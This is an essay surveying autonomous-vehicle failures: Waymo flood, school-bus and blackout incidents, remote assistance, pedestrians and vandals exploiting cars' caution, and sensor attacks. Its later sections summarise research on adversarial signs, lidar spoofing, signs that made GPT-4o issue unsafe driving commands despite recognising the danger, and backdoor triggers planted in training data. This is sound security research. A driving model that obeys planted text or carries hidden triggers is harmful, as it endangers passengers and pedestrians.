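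NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. Waymo acknowledges in the filing that a car can lose control in such water. The car's response to water on fast roads was at fault, because it allowed the car to slow down where it needed to stop.

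As an interim remedy for the flooding, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars would encounter the problem less often, but it did not improve their judgement. The precaution is sensible, though it relies on people predicting where the exceptions will occur.

At emergency scenes, it is harder for outsiders to tell what went wrong. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer drove the car away manually, and firefighters reported up to five more Waymos in the way nearby, according to *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. In July, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded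 a solution, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. If that is why the cars in Austin stood still, the fault lay in a rule that is safe almost everywhere else. The rule sometimes has to give way, because a stop that would delay a passenger by a few minutes in a quiet street can lead to a death if it blocks an ambulance.

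### What remote staff can decide

In remote assistance, staff advise a driverless car from a distance when it cannot resolve a situation. Waymo calls its service "fleet response", and Gizmodo notes that the company avoids any suggestion that people drive its cars remotely. Waymo says the staff supply context and suggestions, while the automated system keeps control of the steering and brakes.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how this division works. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

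The agent answered a factual question, and the software used the answer to determine what the car did. Nobody asked the agent whether the car should pass a bus that was picking up children, a question a person might have thought harder about. The car had stopped correctly before it requested help, so human advice made its behaviour worse. However, five human drivers also passed the bus, and the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop for it.

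Remote staff also cannot help when the decision is urgent. They can help a car that has already stopped, but there is no time to consult them in the second before a crash. A Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 was travelling at 17 mph, or about 7.6 metres a second, and braked without human advice. The child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 after the crash and directed the car to move to the kerb.

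Many cars may also need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent before going and wait until someone answers. This worked for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service within an hour.

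Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It says some had other causes, such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement that Stanford CIS quotes. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

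Yet the design of the cars contributed. Staff can easily handle individual requests for confirmation when exceptions are rare and unrelated, but a power cut creates the same exception at hundreds of junctions. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out. Marking the district gives cars there the context they lacked, so they request confirmation less often and staff no longer have to judge hundreds of junctions individually.

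### Exceptions learned from data

A car that learns to drive from recordings can make exceptions that nobody wrote down. In the simplest method, imitation learning, engineers show a neural network many recorded scenes and adjust it until its trajectories resemble those of the human drivers. If the drivers usually cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van, the network will tend to do so too, without needing an exception to a rule about lines. It also learns from them how soon to return to its lane.

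The network copies bad exceptions in the same way. A recording of the school bus in Austin would show five human drivers passing it while its lights flashed. Engineers can remove such examples or penalise the behaviour in further training, but they have to notice it first. For floods and shootings, by contrast, there may be too few recordings for the network to learn from.

Some newer models therefore describe the scene in words before they choose a path. They build on language models trained on text and images from far beyond driving, including a good deal about floods, fires and police officers. *EMMA* (2024), by Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo, presents a research model that describes the scene, lists the objects that matter and what they are doing, and states a driving decision before it gives a trajectory. Writing out these steps improved its planning by 6.7%. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*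 (2025), a similar model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories.

Waymo's 2025 account of its software describes a language model that handles rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside the fire may be empty, so software that looked only for free space could drive on through the smoke. A model that recognises a burning vehicle can suggest turning round, even if nobody wrote a rule about fires.

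These models are harder to predict than a ranked list of rules. An engineer has to run them to find out what they will do, and a test covers only the scenes that someone thought to include. If a model handles 300 varied emergency scenes without a mistake, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such scenes. Retraining can also change behaviour that had been satisfactory. The school-bus failure shows that behaviour can change even when the rules stay the same. Waymo's software already had a rule about not blocking buses, and the rule caused trouble only after the company changed the predictions that fed into it.

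A model that reasons in words is easier to question, but the words may not have caused its actions. A model could write that it will stop for a bus and then produce a trajectory that passes it. NVIDIA's researchers reported that additional training improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. An investigator who reads the model's explanation after a crash still has to check whether the car's actions matched it, and whether the same scene would lead to the same decision again.

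A fixed check on the finished trajectory, like the one in Waymo's cars, can block some bad decisions regardless of how the model reached them. But if the check treats a solid line as a hard constraint, it will also stop the car from crossing the line to pass a van when doing so is justified. If the check allows exceptions, engineers have to specify when they apply, which is the judgement they had hoped the model would learn.

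## People who exploit a car's caution

People can exploit a self-driving car even when it follows a good rule correctly, because they can predict what it will do. If a car always stops for anyone in its path, one person can hold it in place by standing in front of it, without tampering with its software.

### The crosswalk game

Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed this problem in a 2016 paper, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. The paper treats a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both do badly if neither gives way. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, pedestrians know that drivers don't usually want to run them down, but also that any driver might be drunk, distracted or a sociopath.

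The table below shows the game with invented payoffs, measured in seconds of lost time. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff, and the second is the payoff for the people in the car. A crash counts as a million lost seconds for each side.

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −5 | −10, 0 |

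Suppose one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop. A pedestrian who steps out then loses 100 seconds on average, while one who waits loses only ten, so waiting is better. If the car always yields, the pedestrian loses nothing by stepping out, so stepping out is always the best move. Once someone is in the road, yielding is also best for the people in the car, since it delays them by only five seconds.

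Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises three possible results that Millard-Ball described. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Cities might instead put up fences and fine people who cross illegally. Or people might keep driving themselves, because automated cars would be too slow. Millard-Ball compared riding in one to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

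The argument assumes that people can recognise an automated car and trust it to detect them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that recognising one may be difficult while human drivers are still common. Today's robotaxis are easier to recognise because of their roof sensors.

A self-driving car must never bluff. Human drivers can bluff by creeping forward to suggest that they won't stop, and engineers could program a car to do the same. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reports that Waymo's cars have become a bit more aggressive since they arrived in the city, though they remain very cautious around crosswalks.

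The game also leaves out fines, disapproving bystanders and human drivers in the next lane. Some pedestrians may be more hesitant than the game predicts, because a driverless car offers no eye contact or hand gestures. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* notes that they have only the car's movements to go by. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that he had not tried the experiment in person because the cars always came into view "a bit too late".

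### How people behave around automated cars

The most detailed measurements concern drivers who pull in front of Waymo's cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used a public dataset in which Waymo's cars recorded the positions of nearby road users ten times a second. In 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each, their software found that human drivers cut in front of the Waymo 706 times and in front of other human-driven vehicles nearby 3,172 times.

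Drivers who cut in left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.224). Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were also going faster, at a median of 52 kilometres an hour, compared with 38 for those who cut in front of human drivers. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo was still about 1.7 metres shorter.

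Of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, 9.1% left less than five metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. If drivers exploited the Waymo as fully as the crosswalk game predicts, such close cut-ins should have been more common in front of it too. The median driver who cut in was also travelling 6.9 kilometres an hour faster than the Waymo, so the gap was usually growing.

Alhuraish and colleagues could not observe drivers' intentions. Some may deliberately take advantage of the Waymo, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably. The Waymo also keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may give drivers more room to cut in.

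The study's distances also contain an unexplained inconsistency. For the Waymo, the median smallest distance during the whole lane change was 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. That should be impossible if the lane change includes that moment, so the exact figures need checking.

Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a 2022 field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues, in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle. Soni, Reddy and colleagues attributed the change to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. In 2019, Rahmati and colleagues found that drivers followed an automated vehicle more closely than a human-driven one. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a driver may reasonably feel safer behind a vehicle that moves smoothly.

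The closest thing to a real test with pedestrians took place at walking pace or less. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) programmed a small one-passenger vehicle to play Sequential Chicken, a version of the game of chicken. The software divides each side's path into short steps and chooses full or half speed every half second. It works backwards from the point where the paths cross, calculating the value of each position from the positions that could follow it. Both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to.

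Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the volunteers had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. The person aboard had to make an emergency stop three times. The pedestrians in those cases said afterwards that they had been testing the emergency stop on purpose and would not have pushed so hard without it.

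As Millard-Ball predicted, those three people stepped forward because they knew the vehicle would stop. The other results are harder to apply to a street. The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best when a collision was treated as equivalent to losing only three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a figure of something like millions of seconds in real traffic. Earlier virtual-reality experiments, in which collisions could happen, also produced surprisingly low values. People seem to take risks with a slow or simulated vehicle that they would not take in real traffic.

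*How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* reports a survey in which participants said they would be less willing to cross in front of an automated vehicle where crossing was against the rules (an average of 2.38) than at a pedestrian crossing (4.96). Two types of external display, meant to help pedestrians understand the vehicle, raised the 2.38 average to 2.82 and 2.71. Displays that make a car easier to trust may therefore also make it slightly easier to exploit.

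The drivers' behaviour and the pedestrians' answers do not directly contradict each other, since a driver risks less than someone on foot. But none of these studies measured how often people on real streets step out in front of a car because they know it will stop. The evidence supports the claim that drivers exploit a car's caution to a modest degree, but the takeover of city streets is still a prediction.

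### Blocked cars from 2023 to 2026

People who want to stop a car need much less courage than people who want to get past it. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed in San Francisco that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a robotaxi. Fortune (2023) reported that the group was protesting against Waymo and Cruise before a state vote on expanding their services. The group claimed that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and carried out surveillance. According to KQED, the city's police and fire departments also thought the cars were not ready for public roads.

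The activists suspected that the cone partly blocked the car's lidar. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, instead explains that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard. In either case the car cannot remove the cone itself, and a driverless car has nobody inside to get out and do it, according to an account quoted by the security researcher Schneier (2023) in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*.

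Cones placed on the road can also stop a self-driving car. After Waymo launched its service in Denver in September 2026, an unidentified man began stopping his car in front of its taxis, surrounding them with cones and throwing eggs at them. A Waymo investigator told police of "approximately 30 recorded incidents", according to the police report quoted in Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. The company reported seven of them and sought charges.

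The cones were real objects, unlike the false images and signals that can also mislead a car. Waymo had been in trouble that spring because its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. A car that obeys a road crew's cones will usually obey anyone else's, unless it can also determine whether the cones belong there.

Denver prosecutors declined to charge the man. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman said. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that prosecutors later began collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop him. Nobody had charged him by 3 December, when Stumpf reported on the case in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

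The eggings cost Waymo about $2,000 by most accounts, though Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. One passenger inside a car during an attack felt "more shocked than scared", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). The passengers called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay inside. SFist reports that the attack lasted six minutes, while onlookers gathered and some cheered. The car drove off once the man moved far enough away.

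At about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May, another man stopped a Waymo by grabbing its front bumper. He and a second attacker beat the windscreen with stick-like objects while the passenger, Sherman Watson, sat in the front seat. A remote assistant noticed that the car wasn't moving and decided to call the police. Watson asked the staff to move the car, but they refused because it was blocked, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*.

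Watson was trapped for about ten minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the police classified the attack as malicious mischief and that Waymo refused to give Watson its video.

### The attacker in front and the passenger inside

In both San Francisco attacks, the rule that protected the attacker also kept the passengers within the attacker's reach. A taxi driver could have tried to drive away, perhaps by reversing or edging forward until the attacker moved. SFist asks whether a self-driving car should do the same if it might hit the attacker or a bystander.

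Changing the weights in a planner would not necessarily solve this problem. A planner like the Munich one calculates risk from possible collisions. If the car is standing still and no vehicle is approaching, the passenger's collision risk is close to zero, even if someone is breaking the windscreen. Driving off would add risk for anyone in front of the car. Doubling the weight on the passenger's risk would make little difference, because the risk would still be close to zero. Engineers would first have to make the planner treat assault as a risk.

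There is a good moral case for putting the passenger first. The German ethics commission's principle is that people who create a risk may not sacrifice those who don't, which seems to favour someone trapped in a car over the person attacking it. But the principle helps only if the car can identify the attacker. The man in San Francisco crossed the road in front of Fulop's car before doubling back, so he may have looked like any other pedestrian at first. By the end, a moving car could also have hit onlookers.

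A stationary car gives its passengers some protection, too. Anders Sorman-Nilsson was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on electric bikes surrounded it and tried to open the doors. Sorman-Nilsson told The New York Times that the car felt safer than a taxi because its cameras were recording and a human driver might have panicked and pressed a passenger to hand over a wallet or phone. The car also cannot predict how an attacker will respond if it moves, and someone gripping the bumper could fall under the wheels even at walking pace.

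*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, that ended in several crashes when neither vehicle gave way. The Autoware car had the right of way in a roundabout and did not respond to an aggressive vehicle trying to enter until that vehicle was in its path. Although this was not an attempt at intimidation, a car that pushes forward to make people move also relies on them backing down.

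Too much caution can also endanger other people. In August 2026 two drivers in Denver blamed a collision on an empty Waymo that they said had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Westword reports that, according to Waymo, the car had stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross. State law required drivers to yield there, even without a marked crosswalk.

### Remedies and their costs

The table compares five ways to make cars harder to exploit.

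| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less predictable yielding | Danger to people who step out by mistake | Slow-speed and virtual-reality experiments |
| Anti-bullying cruise control | Rewards the most aggressive drivers; no help against pedestrians | Simulation |
| Discounting the risk of those who cause danger | Less protection for people wrongly blamed | None from the Munich simulations, which left it out |
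| Policing | Limits on ordinary walking; police and court time | Theory and a few criminal cases |
| Remote help | Staff, and delay when many cars need them | Incidents in which staff called police but did not move the car |

In the crosswalk game, less predictable yielding deters pedestrians from stepping out by restoring the risk that a car will hit them. With the payoffs above, a car would have to drive on more than once in 100,000 encounters to make waiting worthwhile for the pedestrian. But this risk cannot deter a small child or someone who hasn't seen the car. If a city's cars met 10,000 such people a day and drove on once in 100,000 encounters, they would hit one about every ten days.

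*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models a similar game with a pedestrian who fears a penalty for jaywalking. In one of its solutions, the vehicle keeps its speed a quarter of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time. If they choose independently, the pedestrian crosses while the vehicle keeps its speed in one encounter out of eight.

Soni and Fox discuss a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone. A smaller penalty has to be imposed more often to deter people. If a close approach feels as bad as losing 20 seconds, the car must make one in more than half of all encounters to deter someone who would save ten seconds by crossing. If it feels as bad as losing three seconds, the value that fitted the volunteers, even coming close every time would not deter that person.

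Engineers can design a car to close a gap before another driver cuts in. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) describes software that estimates another driver's style from their recent movements. The software predicts how that driver would respond to each acceleration the car could make, then chooses the one that best balances safe distance, speed and comfort. The car may speed up to make the gap look too small if the driver hesitates, but it gives way if the driver seems aggressive.

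In simulation, the method improved the researchers' measures of safety by up to 79.8% and comfort by up to 20.8%, compared with ordinary adaptive cruise control. Real drivers may be less predictable than the simulated ones, who followed the kind of mathematical model that the software assumes. Real drivers could also learn that the car yields only to aggressive people, which would give them a reason to drive more aggressively.

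The Munich planner's responsibility factor would give less protection to anyone who caused the danger, but its designers have not yet tested whether it deters people. The factor would do little for a trapped passenger unless the planner counted the assault as a risk.

Policing penalizes people who exploit the car's caution without changing how cautious the car is. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who can ride over a crossing in front of a self-driving car. Adding a fine of 15 points that the cyclist is certain to receive changes the game's solution from riding across to waiting.

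The fine alone was not enough to change the result. Riding across in front of a stopping car was originally worth 20 points to the cyclist, and waiting while the car also stopped was worth 3. The fine reduced the 20 points to 5, which was still more than 3. The result changed because Michieli and Badia also raised the value of waiting to 15, as waiting was now the right choice under the new rules.

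In theory, fines can deter people even if few are caught. If police caught one person in 1,000 in the crosswalk game, a fine worth more than 10,000 seconds of that person's time would be enough to outweigh the ten seconds saved by each crossing. At the US travel-time value of $13.30 an hour, that is about $37. But real pedestrians may ignore such a small chance of being caught, and police would also fine people who cross an empty street without bothering anyone.

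Prosecuting people who attack or trap cars is easier to justify, but it has a mixed record. In August 2025 the San Francisco District Attorney announced four vandalism charges against one man in *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES*. Prosecutors alleged that he had put a cone on one car's sensors and caved in the windscreen of another with a passenger inside. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that he was already on release in other cases, including one over a damaged Waymo. If the allegations are true, the earlier Waymo case did not deter him. In Denver, blocking a car without damaging it did not lead to a charge.

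Remote staff can judge situations that the car cannot. They could probably tell through the cameras that a ring of cones around a single taxi was not roadworks, and let the car push a cone aside or reverse down an empty street without threatening a pedestrian. However, remote staff did not free the passengers in either San Francisco attack. They would need permission to move a car under attack, a clear view all round it and some way to be sure that nobody was under the wheels. If attackers surrounded the car completely, staff would still have to wait for the police.

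## False sensor input

In sensor deception, someone places objects, images or signals in the world so that a car perceives something false. A planner can then apply every ethical rule correctly and still hurt someone, because it applies them to a scene that doesn't exist. The cones around the taxis in Denver were not sensor deception, since they were real and the cars detected them correctly.

### How false inputs change an ethical choice

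A planner like the Munich one compares trajectories using several facts about each road user, so it depends on correctly identifying which objects are people. If the software labels a cyclist as a plastic bag, the planner leaves the cyclist's risk out of the total and the maximum acceptable risk no longer protects them. In Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions, a pedestrian mistaken for an object would fall from the top to the bottom.

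The number of people matters because the planner adds up their risks. Suppose one trajectory exposes a real cyclist to a risk of 0.02, and another exposes three projected figures to a risk of 0.01 each. A planner that minimises total risk calculates a total of 0.03 for the figures, so it chooses the trajectory that endangers the cyclist.

An error in measured speed or mass changes how severe an injury the software predicts. In the earlier example of a car hitting a bicycle from behind, the cyclist's speed changed by about 17 kilometres an hour. If the sensors wrongly put the bicycle's speed at 30 instead of 18, the estimated change falls below 6 and the software predicts a much milder injury. An error in mass has less effect. If the software mistakes the 90-kilogram bicycle and rider for a 400-kilogram motorcycle, the estimate falls only to about 15.

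False readings can also distort a predicted path. If a cyclist falsely appears to drift towards the kerb, the predicted overlap with the car shrinks and a narrow pass looks safe. Finally, the planner may need to identify who broke a traffic rule. If it detects a stop sign that isn't there, it may assign responsibility to a cyclist who rode past it, and a high enough responsibility factor would then send the car closer to that cyclist.

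These effects are inferences from the planners' formulas. None of the attack studies described below targeted an explicitly ethical planner. Many of the same attacks would also affect ordinary planners, which need positions, speeds and paths too but rely less on how many people are present or who is at fault.

### Altered signs and projected images

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. More recent tests suggest that an attack that works on one car seldom works on another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons and at no more than 5 mph. The signs carried stickers,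 based on three earlier studies, that were meant to prevent the cars from detecting the signs.

Of 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both on the same car model, hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original studies had reported an average of 51.6% on academic software. Three runs is a small sample, since a sticker that works half the time would succeed in all three about one time in eight. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the tests don't show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

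*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a traffic sign fitted with an infrared display that a car's camera registers but a person would probably miss. The display caused sign classifiers to misread the sign, though the attack targeted only the classifiers, not a complete car.

Projected images can add things to a scene without altering any object in it. *Ghost Attack* (2026) summarises earlier work by Nassi and colleagues, who projected flat pictures of pedestrians and road signs that driver-assistance systems mistook for real ones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of a small wheeled robot. Over ten runs, its steering differed from normal by an average of 0.274 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.018 without the projection. The attack did not raise the processing load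 on the robot's computer, so a monitor that checked only for unusual processing would have missed it.

The study measured the change in steering rather than a success rate. The robot moved at one to two metres a second under controlled lighting and had a single camera, with no other sensor to check its images against.

*PHANTOM* (2025) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test pictures drawn in distorted perspective so that they look like solid objects from an approaching car. In evening and night scenes, the pictures fooled camera-based perception 50% to 100% of the time at distances of four to seven metres. A car at 20 mph covers seven metres in about 0.8 seconds, which leaves little time to check whether the object is real.

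### False laser returns

An attacker who sends false laser light to a car's lidar can make it detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how, in a simulator, a false vehicle five to eight metres ahead could make a fast-moving car brake hard. Until recently, physical tests involved stationary or very slow targets.

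*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes attacks on a lidar mounted on a real car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The car drove along a private test road towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian from the lidar's detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance. The experiment tested only detection, and the software did not drive the car.

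Some newer lidars check whether returning pulses are their own. A modified attack on one of these succeeded 100% of the time at 60 kilometres an hour when the pedestrian was more than 40 metres away. It succeeded 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. But at that distance the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so the attack may have made little difference there.

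The researchers then tested a complete vehicle, a small research platform with an older lidar, driven by Autoware software. It stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but under attack it failed to detect the car and drove into it at about 5 kilometres an hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped in front of a wall that existed only in the lidar data and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

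These tests show that false laser returns can control a vehicle's motion, though at low speed and with software that relied on lidar to find obstacles. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their equipment is costly and that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures. Cheaper attacks may be possible, since *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary mirrors can add objects to lidar data or remove them. In Autoware, the mirrors disrupted object detection and led to hazardous driving.

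### Text that driving models obey

Models that interpret scenes in words can read signs, including signs an attacker has written for them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL. They used street images and a small robot car with another robot parked in its path. The table shows how often each model gave the driving command the attacker wanted.

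| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street images not used in designing the sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The attack worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading ability. InternVL gave the attacker's command for a third of the street images even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only part of the attack's 51.3% success rate on that model. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Neither model had special training for driving, and a commercial car would have other software between the model and the car's controls.

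GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one test with the robot, its output identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In a street scene, it instructed a left turn while people were crossing. The model had treated a stranger's sign as an authority, much as a car might mistake a passer-by's wave for a police officer's, so better pedestrian detection would not have prevented these errors.

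A car can't ignore all text, because real signs contain it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) presents a defence that checks whether text is relevant to the car. In one edited street scene, an unprotected model turned right because a billboard displayed "TURN RIGHT", while the protected model drove straight on. In another, the unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign and the protected one stopped. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the defence would fail.

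### From a fooled component to a moving car

A false detection changes a car's motion only if the rest of the software acts on it. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks to their consequences, lists conditions under which hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision. The car must rely mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data, and the attack must continue with little interruption when the object is close.

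In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested three complete driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. Each agent combined a learned model with other software. The researchers knew the models' internal parameters and placed patterns on the simulated road without changing the agents.

Patterns designed to stop the car succeeded against all three agents. Patterns designed to steer it off course initially failed against TCP and NEAT, although they changed the direction the learned models produced. Both agents compare that direction with the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS point if the two differ too much. Even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. With the GPS rules switched off, the pattern made TCP leave its lane,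 but NEAT's steering controller still kept the car on course. The GPS rules alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

GPS can reveal a wrong turn but not whether the road ahead is clear, which may help explain why stopping the car was easier. It would also help little with most of an ethical planner's choices. For example, a car follows the same route whether it passes a cyclist closely or leaves a wide gap, so a GPS rule would accept either.

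In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) also used CARLA, with an agent that describes the scene in words before driving. Simulated pedestrians wore shirts with a picture of a red flower, which hid a pattern meant to make the software see a stop sign. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, even though the agent reported more stop signs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half the pattern, stopped the car in five of ten runs when they kept pace with it, but never when they stood still.

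An unmodified flower picture split between two walking pedestrians stopped the car in three runs, and ordinary shirts stopped it in one. With only ten runs per condition, chance could explain even the difference between five stops and one. The detection results are more relevant to ethics. The agent reported pedestrians an average of 1.6 times per run when the two walked in patterned shirts and 4.6 times when they wore ordinary ones. The car only stopped unnecessarily, but an ethical planner given the same reports might have left two people out of its calculation.

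### Triggers hidden in training data

An attacker can also corrupt a car's training data, which removes the need to fake anything in the scene. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, planted hidden triggers in data used to train simulated driving agents. The altered data taught an agent to turn left suddenly when, for example, two cars passed it at the same moment. The attacker needs access to the training data, which a company hired to label the data might have.

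The table shows how often an agent failed to complete its route in 100 runs per condition when 10% of its training data had been altered.

| Route | Clean agent | Altered agent, no trigger | Altered agent, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% | 100% |

On the easy and medium routes, the altered agent failed no more often than the clean one until the trigger appeared, so ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the problem. The researchers also trained the agent to ignore similar events, such as a single car passing. More complicated triggers worked less reliably. One that combined sudden braking with overtaking produced a failure rate of only 56% on the hard route.

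Chen and colleagues tried two defences. Smoothing the recorded paths before training reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the trigger caused braking, but failures stayed at 100% when the trigger caused a left turn. A training method that limits the influence of unusual data prevented neither kind of failure. The simulator gave the agents accurate summaries of the road, so the study doesn't show whether the triggers would work through real cameras and lidar.

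A written cost formula like the Munich planner's does not learn from data, so it could not pick up a trigger this way. But that planner relies on a neural network to predict paths, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that planted triggers in prediction models. EthicAR would be more directly exposed because its network learns which manoeuvre to choose.

### Defences and their cost

Comparing sensors can expose many deceptions. A projected image of a pedestrian has no depth for lidar to measure, and a pedestrian hidden from lidar may still be visible to a camera. But engineers must decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people, each report a person in 1% of empty scenes, and make their errors independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses one person in 10,000 but brakes in about 2% of empty scenes.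 If it brakes only when both report a person, it misses about 2% of people but brakes in only one empty scene in 10,000. An attacker who can fool one sensor can therefore make the car brake for a nonexistent person under the first rule, or prevent it from braking for a real person under the second.

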